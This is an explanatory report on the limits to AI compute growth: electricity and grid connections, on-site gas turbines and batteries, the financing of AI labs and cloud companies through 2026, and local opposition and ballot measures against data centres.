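Discussions of AI and electricity often merge three questions: whether enough energy exists, whether the grid can deliver it to a given site, and how soon. The world has enough energy, but the existing grid can't deliver it to many of the places where developers want to build, and enlarging the grid usually takes longer than building a data centre. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) therefore treats "speed-to-power", how fast a site can get electricity for its chips, as the key to understanding what developers do.

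### How much energy data centres need

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts their consumption in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 415 billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that consumption rose by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, and by 50% at data centres focused on AI. The IEA's latest annual report, the World Energy Outlook 2026, projects 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI sites account for about three quarters of the projected increase.

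These amounts are small compared with the world's total electricity consumption. The IEA puts that total at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and expects it to reach 30,700 TWh in 2027, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). That two-year increase of 2,100 TWh is four times what data centres are expected to add by 2030.

The United States has less slack. Anthropic has estimated that the country's AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 2028, about a tenth of average American power output in 2023. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity use will grow by almost 2% in the United States in 2026 and by 5.5% in China, so a large grid can evidently expand faster than the American one is.

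Data centres also concentrate their demand. New Carlisle, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking, can draw about 1 GW, roughly as much as the largest aluminium smelters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every 13 months. At that pace, the largest site would need about 8 GW by early 2030, more than the 6.8 GW capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest American power plant. Developers also often want to build in the same few regions. According to the IEA, planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support at peak, although it doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

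### From application to connection

A developer first secures a site and asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a certain size. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load to see whether any line or substation would overload at peak demand or after a fault. They use the results to determine which upgrades the grid needs and what they will cost. After the developer signs an agreement and pays a deposit, the utility builds the lines and installs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which cuts off faulty circuits. Finally, technicians test the equipment and switch the site on, usually in stages.

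| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Data centre building | 1–2 years |
| Switchgear | 45–80 weeks |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Complete grid connection | As long as 5–10 years in many places |

Most of these figures come from the IEA's 2026 report. The time for transmission lines is from an IEA report of April 2025, and the time for switchgear is from Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a supplier's blog and a weaker source. Some of the waits overlap, because a developer can order transformers while engineers are still studying the grid. But nobody can order equipment for a new line until the study has shown that the grid needs one, and each study depends on which other projects are likely to connect nearby.

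Turbines are scarce because buyers worldwide want them. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, and the IEA reports that buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the market, so total orders were roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year, so filling those orders would take them more than two years, on top of the existing backlog. Only about a tenth of the American orders were directly for data centres, so AI companies are competing mainly with utilities. As waits have lengthened, buyers have also begun ordering early to keep their place in the queue.

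The IEA also describes a severe worldwide shortage of power engineers, site technicians and workers who can build transformers, and training them takes years.

### Why connection queues overstate demand

In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 GW to 125 GW in less than a year. The regulator, Ofgem, attributes at least 80 GW of the increase to data centres, according to *The AI infrastructure paradox*, a technology executive's opinion piece in TechRadar. An article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology implies that the country's peak demand is about 45 GW. If developers built every data centre in the queue, the British electricity system would have to triple in size.

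Texas has an even longer queue. Its grid has never had to supply more than about 85 GW at once.

| Date | Requests from large users in Texas |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| April 2025 | 130 GW |
| January 2026 | Over 230 GW |
| April 2026 | Over 410 GW |

The last figure comes from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. They estimate that 311 GW of the Texas requests, about three quarters, are for data centres that nobody is likely to build.

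Developers have good reasons to request more power than they need. A company that needs one gigawatt can apply in four places and build wherever it gets an answer first, which adds four gigawatts to the queues. Several developers may also apply on behalf of the same prospective tenant. Applying costs little compared with losing a place in the queue. A new Texas law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000, a few millionths of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The law also requires proof that the developer controls the site, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative applications began to slow after it took effect. Ofgem has proposed commitment fees and checks on developers' finances.

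A long queue is therefore poor evidence of how much electricity AI will use. But it still delays serious projects, because engineers have to study the speculative ones too.

### Were half of the data centres planned for 2026 late?

In spring 2026 many news sites reported that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. The figure comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a data company, which found that 30–50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to open that year. About 140 projects were due, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW, but builders had started on only about 5 GW. Since a data centre typically takes 12–18 months to build, Sightline concluded that much of the rest would be late. Developers had also missed their dates for 26% of the capacity expected in 2025.

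On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts, and other outlets soon published blunter versions. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* said in its headline that nearly half of the planned American data centres had been "canceled or delayed", although its text said only that this was likely. Within a few weeks, a forecast that some of the world's new capacity would miss a deadline had become news that American projects were collapsing.

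Sightline's numbers implied growth even with delays. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW slipped past 2026, about 8 to 11 GW would still open that year, compared with a record of nearly 6 GW in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat that record.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think that Sightline's data are also too incomplete to support the forecast. They say satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. They also argue that most of the supposedly late capacity was announced by inexperienced developers, and that no careful analyst would have expected it in 2026. Over six months, their own forecast for sites that the big cloud companies build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented sites changed by less than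 5%. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it benefits from casting doubt on others.

Chip sales provide an independent check and support SemiAnalysis on coverage. Companies added the equivalent of about 10 million H100 chips in 2025. Even if the new chips needed a third less power than an H100 for the same computing, they would draw about 11 GW with their servers and cooling (10 million × 1.7 kilowatts × ⅔), nearly twice what Sightline counted. Some of the chips went into existing buildings, and others may have been waiting for space, but Sightline probably missed a lot of construction.

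There is no full count for 2026 yet. In September the IEA was tracking 93 purpose-built AI data centres with a combined capacity of 17 GW, ten times as much as two years earlier. Such fast growth would be unlikely if half the projects had stalled, though some sites may still have opened late. For 2027, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites an estimate that, as of April, builders had started on only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced. The sites were due to open nine to twenty months later, so it would be normal for work on some of them not to have begun.

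Delays are common. The developer of a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Suppliers were late, and fitting the cooling equipment took longer than building the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that delivery took ten or eleven months, which is still fast by the industry's standards.

### Why developers pay for quick power

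Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100 and its supporting equipment continuously for a year costs:

1.7 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $1,190

At Patel's 2024 price of $2 an hour, renting the chip costs about $17,500 a year, so electricity accounts for about 7% of the rent. According to the IEA, a leading AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt including the chips, or $8,000–10,000 a year spread over five years. A kilowatt of continuous power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700 a year, or roughly 7–9% of that amount.

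If a developer can start a year earlier by paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip costs about $1,790 more a year. Renting out the chip for that extra year would bring in enough to cover the surcharge for almost ten years. This overstates the benefit, because the rent also has to pay for the chip and other running costs. But a company that has already bought its chips loses money every month they sit idle, while newer models reduce their value. High electricity prices are therefore unlikely to hold AI back.

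But paying more only helps the industry as a whole if it leads manufacturers to make more equipment. When one developer outbids another for a turbine, the total supply of power stays the same. High bids give manufacturers a reason to expand, and the leading turbine makers are adding capacity, but the IEA expects this to take time.

### Gas turbines on site

Many American developers plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, mostly from natural gas. The best-known precedent is a data centre in Tennessee, which started up with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025. The operator removed some of them once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection and 150 megawatts of backup batteries. By August 2026 the IEA had found about 180 gigawatts of planned American gas plants linked to data centres, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı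 uyardı*. The world's turbine makers would need more than three years to supply that much, even if they sold to nobody else.

Few of these plants have been built. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of on-site projects and found that 75% of the capacity was still at the planning stage in February 2026, down from almost 90% a year earlier. Another 11% was at sites where structures were visible. The completed share was still about 5%.

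On-site plants also have to be larger than the data centres they supply. Operators want power for at least 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes of interruption, but a single gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time. Suppose a data centre needs 1 GW, each turbine supplies 100 megawatts and is available 95% of the time, and breakdowns are independent. The chance that ten turbines are all running is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Spare turbines improve the odds quickly:

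| Turbines installed | Time with at least ten running | Shortfall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 99.7% | 27 hours |
| 15 | 99.995% | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 99.9994% | 3 minutes |

The data centre therefore needs 1.6 GW of turbines, within the IEA's range of 1.3–1.7 GW. It would need more if the turbines were less reliable. Breakdowns aren't always independent, because turbines that share a gas pipeline all stop if it fails, so a cautious operator will also want stored fuel. The idle equipment makes the power expensive. With turbines that are available 85% of the time, the IEA estimates a cost of 18–22 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with as little as 6 cents from the grid in states such as Texas. By the arithmetic above, many developers could afford the higher price.

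Data centres that generate their own power may still have to wait. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was to generate all its electricity from gas. The developers applied for two separate sets of turbines, each just under the emissions limit that would have brought stricter rules, and state officials found the margins too thin to enforce. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which emit far less but still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

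The International Energy Agency doubts that building gas plants on site is reliably faster than connecting to the grid. It projects 15–27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030, enough to supply 9–20 GW of data centres, or 6–13% of the growth in American capacity. Small nuclear reactors will come too late to help much, since the first commercial ones should start operating around 2030.

### Batteries, flexible use and distributed training

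Batteries can smooth out swings in power use that are too fast for gas turbines to follow. Chips that train a model together calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use jumps up and down. The IEA cites a training site whose demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical small turbine takes about five minutes to start up and reach full output, and once running it can change its output by about half its capacity per minute. Batteries and capacitors absorb the difference on site or keep the swings from disturbing the local grid. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of longer-lasting batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. Batteries can also supply a site through a few hours of peak demand, but other sources have to generate the electricity that charges them. China has about 99% of the factory capacity for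 the most common type of battery, so a trade dispute could interrupt the supply.

A more promising way to connect sooner is to use less power when the grid is under strain. Grid operators size their equipment for a few peak hours, and much of it has room to spare for the rest of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its demand in those peak hours may not have to wait for upgrades. This would cost little. Switching off an H100 for 50 hours a year loses $100 in rent at $2 an hour, whereas waiting another year for a connection loses $17,500. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) points out that data centre operators can move many AI tasks to another time or place. A training run can pause and resume from a saved copy. Users' questions need immediate answers, so a company would have to send them to another site or use batteries. Texas has made such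 cuts a condition of connecting new large users. Flexible use doesn't help a site that has no line or transformer.

Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres, each with its own power connection. According to Epoch AI, Google probably trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, this way. Epoch AI projected that a training run in 2030 would need 6 GW but expected a single campus to supply only 2–5 GW, so distributed training may be necessary to stay on trend. It requires very fast data links between the sites, which Epoch AI thought would be easier to obtain than the power. Spreading the work lets a developer use power connections it already has, but it does not increase the total power available.

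### How much compute the projected electricity could run

The IEA's outlook takes the bottlenecks into account and implies that AI compute will grow much more slowly than it has recently. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, including servers and cooling. The IEA's 2026 report projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will slightly more than triple by 2030. It also finds that chips do 30–40% more computing per watt each year. At 35% a year, computing per watt would rise by a factor of 4.5 over five years, so total compute in 2030 would be about 13 times its 2025 level.

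For comparison, the World Energy Outlook projects that the world's data centre capacity will grow from 120 GW to about 240 GW by the end of the decade. The second case below assumes that AI gets all of the new capacity, and the third assumes that installed compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Case | Power for AI in 2030 | Annual growth in compute | Compute in 2030 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
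| AI-focused electricity use triples | 90 GW | 1.7-fold | 13 |
| AI gets all new data-centre capacity | 150 GW | 1.9-fold | 22 |
| Recent growth in compute continues | 650 GW | 2.5-fold | 98 |

The last case would take more electricity than all American power stations produced on average in 2023, so growth in total compute will very probably slow before 2030 unless chips become efficient much faster than they have so far. But it may not slow soon. On the recent trend, AI would use about 100 GW at the end of 2027 and would not pass the IEA's figure for all data centres until 2029. The IEA may also be too cautious. It assumes that electricity use at AI sites will grow by about 25% a year, though it grew by 50% in 2025. It also expects companies to add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, but Patel thinks they already add that much. Epoch AI's researchers argued in a December 2025 newsletter,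 listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe.

Power use by the largest training runs could keep growing for longer than total AI power. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of about 10 GW for the largest run in 2030 is 7–11% of the power in the first two cases. A developer could probably assemble that much by diverting chips from experiments and customers.

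## Will the money last?

Manufacturers and utilities build for AI only if someone pays them. Most of the money has come from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which until recently could cover their capital spending (on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets) with cash from their ordinary operations. By late 2026 three of them no longer could. The AI laboratories that rent their data centres had also promised to pay far more than they were earning.

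### Who pays for the build-out

The four companies' capital spending was $413 billion in 2025. In January 2026 they planned to spend roughly $640 billion that year, and by the end of October their plans had reached $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Nearly all of these figures are the companies' own. For 2027, Amazon and Google have said only that they will spend considerably more. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the largest cloud companies.

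Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Borrowing covers part of the shortfall. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Meta has also tried to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

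Other companies carry some of the debt. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes deals in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, backs most of the debt in the first deal, which is worth $35 billion. In October it announced another, worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, Broadcom would bear part of the loss.

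Suppliers also invest in their customers. Nvidia has backed some of the AI companies that buy its chips, and Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic. Critics call such deals circular, because the supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue. But the amounts in Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, suggest that Google's and Amazon's investments cover less than half of what Anthropic has promised to pay them. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain targets. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, so the full $43 billion would cover only 38% of that. Amazon's $33 billion would cover 30% of the $110 billion Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors.

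### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic reserves computing capacity through contracts lasting one to twenty years. By November 2026 it had committed about $895 billion, with about $70 billion due within twelve months (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of these by value, so it has to pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it.

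Anthropic looks able to afford the next year's payments. It was earning revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October and raised $107 billion by selling shares in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). After those payments, it still owes about $825 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $83 billion a year, slightly more than its entire revenue at the October rate.

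OpenAI's plans are about as large. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company told investors in February that its compute would cost about $600 billion, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion. The presentation also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in. OpenAI could cut this planned spending more easily than spending it had already signed contracts for.

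Adding these promises together would count some of the money twice. Google, for instance, has $924 billion of purchase commitments of its own, and some of that presumably pays for capacity it has already sold to Anthropic.

### Revenue and losses

American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the part-year figures. OpenAI has not published one. Its 2025 figures come from leaked audited accounts and from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron says in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) that the Financial Times verified the leaked accounts. The third-quarter figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the forecasts from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Anthropic's 2025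 results come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Company and period | Revenue | Loss or cash used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $21 billion operating loss | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion operating loss | Press reports of an investor presentation |
| OpenAI, 2026 forecast | About $35 billion | $45 billion of cash | Unnamed sources |
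| OpenAI, 2027 forecast | $105 billion | $40 billion of cash | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion operating loss | Audited accounts |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion operating loss | Company-stated |

The 2026 revenue forecast for OpenAI is a third of the 2027 one, because the company reportedly expects revenue to triple.

Some headlines gave much larger losses. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly loans that lenders can exchange for shares. These agreements become more valuable to lenders as Anthropic's valuation rises, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company when this happens, so the operating loss is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

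The two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable either. Anthropic includes what customers pay for its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. Investors tried to put both on the same basis, which helped produce a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue in September. OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

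### Four trillion dollars in 2029

The midpoint of the four companies' plans for 2026 is $730 billion, 77% more than they spent in 2025. The table shows what would happen if their spending kept growing at that rate, assuming that US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.3% |
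| 2027 | $1.29 trillion | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $2.29 trillion | 6.5% |
| 2029 | $4.05 trillion | 11% |

British railway investment in the 1840s, one of Aschenbrenner's precedents, averaged about 4% of GDP a year. At this pace, four companies' spending would pass 4% of American GDP in 2028 and exceed all of it by 2034. American output is not a strict limit, because the companies also build and sell abroad. But the world economy is only about four times as large, and their spending would exceed world output less than three years later.

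The companies would run out of lenders much earlier. Bank of America estimates that their spending will exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027, which implies operating cash flow of about $1 trillion. If that grew by 20% a year, roughly as fast as large technology companies' revenue has been growing, it would reach $1.44 trillion in 2029. The companies would need another $2.6 trillion from lenders and shareholders that year, more than six times the borrowing that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027. To avoid needing outside money, they would have to double their cash flow in 2028 and again in 2029.

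Investors might supply such sums if the equipment earned enough. About 65% of Google's infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest goes on data centres, with lives of seven to forty years. In the table, spending from 2026 to 2029 adds up to $8.4 trillion. With Google's proportions and an average life of twenty years for the buildings, the yearly cost of wear and obsolescence would be:

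(0.65 × $8.4 trillion ÷ 6) + (0.35 × $8.4 trillion ÷ 20) ≈ $1.1 trillion

Electricity, salaries and profit would add to that. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably take in about $90 billion in 2026, if OpenAI meets its forecast and Anthropic earns revenue at its October rate for the rest of the year. If their combined revenue doubled every year, it would reach about $700 billion in 2029, which wouldn't cover even the wear. If it tripled every year, it would reach $2.4 trillion. The cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better-targeted advertising, so the laboratories' revenue doesn't have to cover all these costs. But capital spending can't keep growing by 77% a year for long unless AI revenue grows at least as fast, or AI makes the whole economy grow far faster than it ever has.

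### The forecast of a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, applies similar reasoning to the computing systems that train the largest models. It estimates that a system of 100,000 H100 chips cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate of growth, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as the amount a dollar buys, which has risen about 1.4-fold a year. With rising budgets, the compute in the largest systems had been growing 3.55-fold a year.

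Several readers thought this overstated the slowdown. One pointed out that chip designers would have to accept lower profits if their customers stopped increasing their budgets. The essay's author replied that this could cut costs by at most about 60%, which makes up for less than three years of slower growth. Another reader expected compute to still grow 1.56-fold a year as factories kept expanding and chips kept improving. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase that the author expects between 2022 and 2028 would take 17 years instead of 22, which would still be a severe slowdown.

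The main reply is that revenue has so far risen with capability, so budgets could keep growing. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the labs' revenue had been tripling each year. At that rate, they would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

Growth in 2026 has been faster than that. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $18 billion in 2025, so $90 billion in 2026 would be a fivefold increase, and Anthropic alone would have grown nearly twelvefold. Spending is also slightly ahead of the essay's projection, since the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic expects to pay $125–150 billion for additional Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031. That is about what the essay expected a training system to cost in 2028, although Anthropic will receive the chips over several years and use many of them to serve customers.

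The fastest revenue growth may also be over. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Four quarters at 47% would still multiply revenue by 4.7. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in the year that growing fivefold instead of tenfold could bankrupt a company that had bought compute for the higher rate. Anthropic also earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, down from $2.08 in the second.

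The forecast will be easier to judge once revenue for 2027 and 2028 is known. If the two laboratories' revenue triples in both years, they will take in about $800 billion in 2028, and a $770 billion system in 2030 becomes conceivable. If it only doubles each year, they will take in about $360 billion, and the system would cost more than twice that. Doubling seems more likely, because few companies that large keep tripling their revenue, and shortages of electricity and lithography machines may limit how much compute the laboratories can sell. The results of 2026 therefore make it more plausible that a slowdown will come later, but they are weak evidence that it won't come at all.

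### Strain and strength in late 2026

Doubts about AI spending first hurt companies that depend on borrowed money. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. Its net loss was $709 million (Fakti prints "billion", evidently a slip), so it would have made a small profit without the interest. CoreWeave plans capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026, which will probably add to its debt. Its shares had lost a third of their value since January. Shares in IREN, a similar company, fell 42% in a month after its net debt rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion.

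Investors have also punished much richer companies. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day in late October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Negative free cash flow was part of the reason, but Google's search revenue had also grown more slowly than analysts expected. By 19 November the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, had fallen more than 11% since early October.

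Demand for computing has held up better than share prices. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 48%, and Microsoft's chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply. The company lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion but blamed late deliveries from other companies.

Investors have become more selective, but they were also willing to buy shares in an AI laboratory during the sell-off. Anthropic priced its shares above its first proposed range, and they closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026).

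Tight credit could slow even a laboratory with plenty of cash. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. If credit became scarce or expensive, it said, capacity under contract "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

### If investment fell suddenly

The largest cloud companies could keep building for some time without borrowing. Bank of America estimates that if they paid nothing to shareholders, they could spend about $1 trillion in 2027 from cash flow alone, more than in 2026. But some of that cash comes from AI laboratories that themselves depend on investors, so a general loss of investor confidence would reduce it.

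A fall in spending would slow the growth of compute, but companies would still have the chips they had already installed. If recent growth continues through the end of 2026, the world will then have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s. The table shows the total at the end of each year, in millions of H100 equivalents. It assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before and that no chips wear out.

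| Spending after 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises enough for additions to grow 2.5-fold a year | 103 | 259 | 650 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 75 | 124 | 193 |
| Halves in 2027 and stays there | 58 | 82 | 116 |
| Stops completely | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Even if spending halved, the total would nearly triple in three years, growing about 1.4-fold a year compared with more than 2.5-fold on the recent trend. High memory prices could make growth slower than in the table, while a glut of unsold chips could make it faster.

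The buildings, grid connections, power plants, trained models and the algorithms behind them would also remain. A crash would make computing cheaper to rent, so a laboratory with cash could take over capacity its bankrupt rivals had used. The surviving leader might then have more compute than before, even as the industry stopped growing. The lasting damage would come later, if manufacturers cancelled factories due to open around 2030.

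Research would probably slow after a delay. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate. Researchers would use what they had more efficiently, and they would still have many untried ideas from the years of expansion. If that guess is right, a crash in 2027 would halve the rate by 2029 or 2030.

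## Will governments and local communities permit it?

A company with the money to build a data centre still needs permission. A town or county must approve the building, state officials issue pollution permits and decide who pays for new power lines, and national governments decide which chips may cross their borders. Any of them can refuse, though a national government can sometimes overrule a town. AI developers can also choose to hold back, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026.

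### What residents object to

Residents complain most often about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a catalogue of American disputes up to March 2025. Republican officials more often criticise tax breaks and Democrats environmental damage, but both worry about strain on the grid. Many developers now plan their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but these plans tend to attract additional opponents.

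Some objections concern fairness. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement against data centres largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from xAI's data centre. An organiser in Florida says companies choose marginalised, mostly Black communities for these sites.

Polls find majorities against building data centres locally. Six in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), 75% opposed a data centre in their community. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports a November 2026 NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters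 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters had a local data centre in mind.

### Permits and electricity rates

Local authorities make most permit decisions. A developer that wants to build on farmland usually has to apply for rezoning. A planning commission holds hearings and makes a recommendation, which elected officials don't always follow when they vote. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly opposed a $750 million data centre campus in July 2024, but the city council approved it two months later. Residents who oppose an approval can sue or vote the officials out. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre, according to Data Center Watch.

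State utility commissions generally set electricity rates. If a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a data centre and the commission spreads the cost over all customers, households pay part of it, and they pay more if the data centre never opens. States therefore increasingly require developers to commit in advance. In Virginia, developers that sign contracts from January will have to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt, according to *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), an analysis by the energy research firm Rystad Energy.

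For a one-gigawatt site, the collateral could reach $1.5 billion, or 3–4% of the $40–50 billion that the IEA's figures imply for the whole data centre. A developer with a paying tenant can probably afford that, but a speculator who reserved the same capacity in four places would have to put up as much as $6 billion. Texas regulators have also proposed a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their connection facilities, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Such rules are unlikely to slow the largest projects much, because a leading AI company loses far more by waiting a year than by paying for a substation.

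### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of them.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for instance on large sites | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
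| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Permission or terms for a particular site | 6 | Rejected |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Rejected |

The last measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the industry's only win. All the votes were local, although The New Republic's headline said that ten states had voted to ban data centres. Only 17 of the measures were full or partial bans, and nine merely expressed an opinion.

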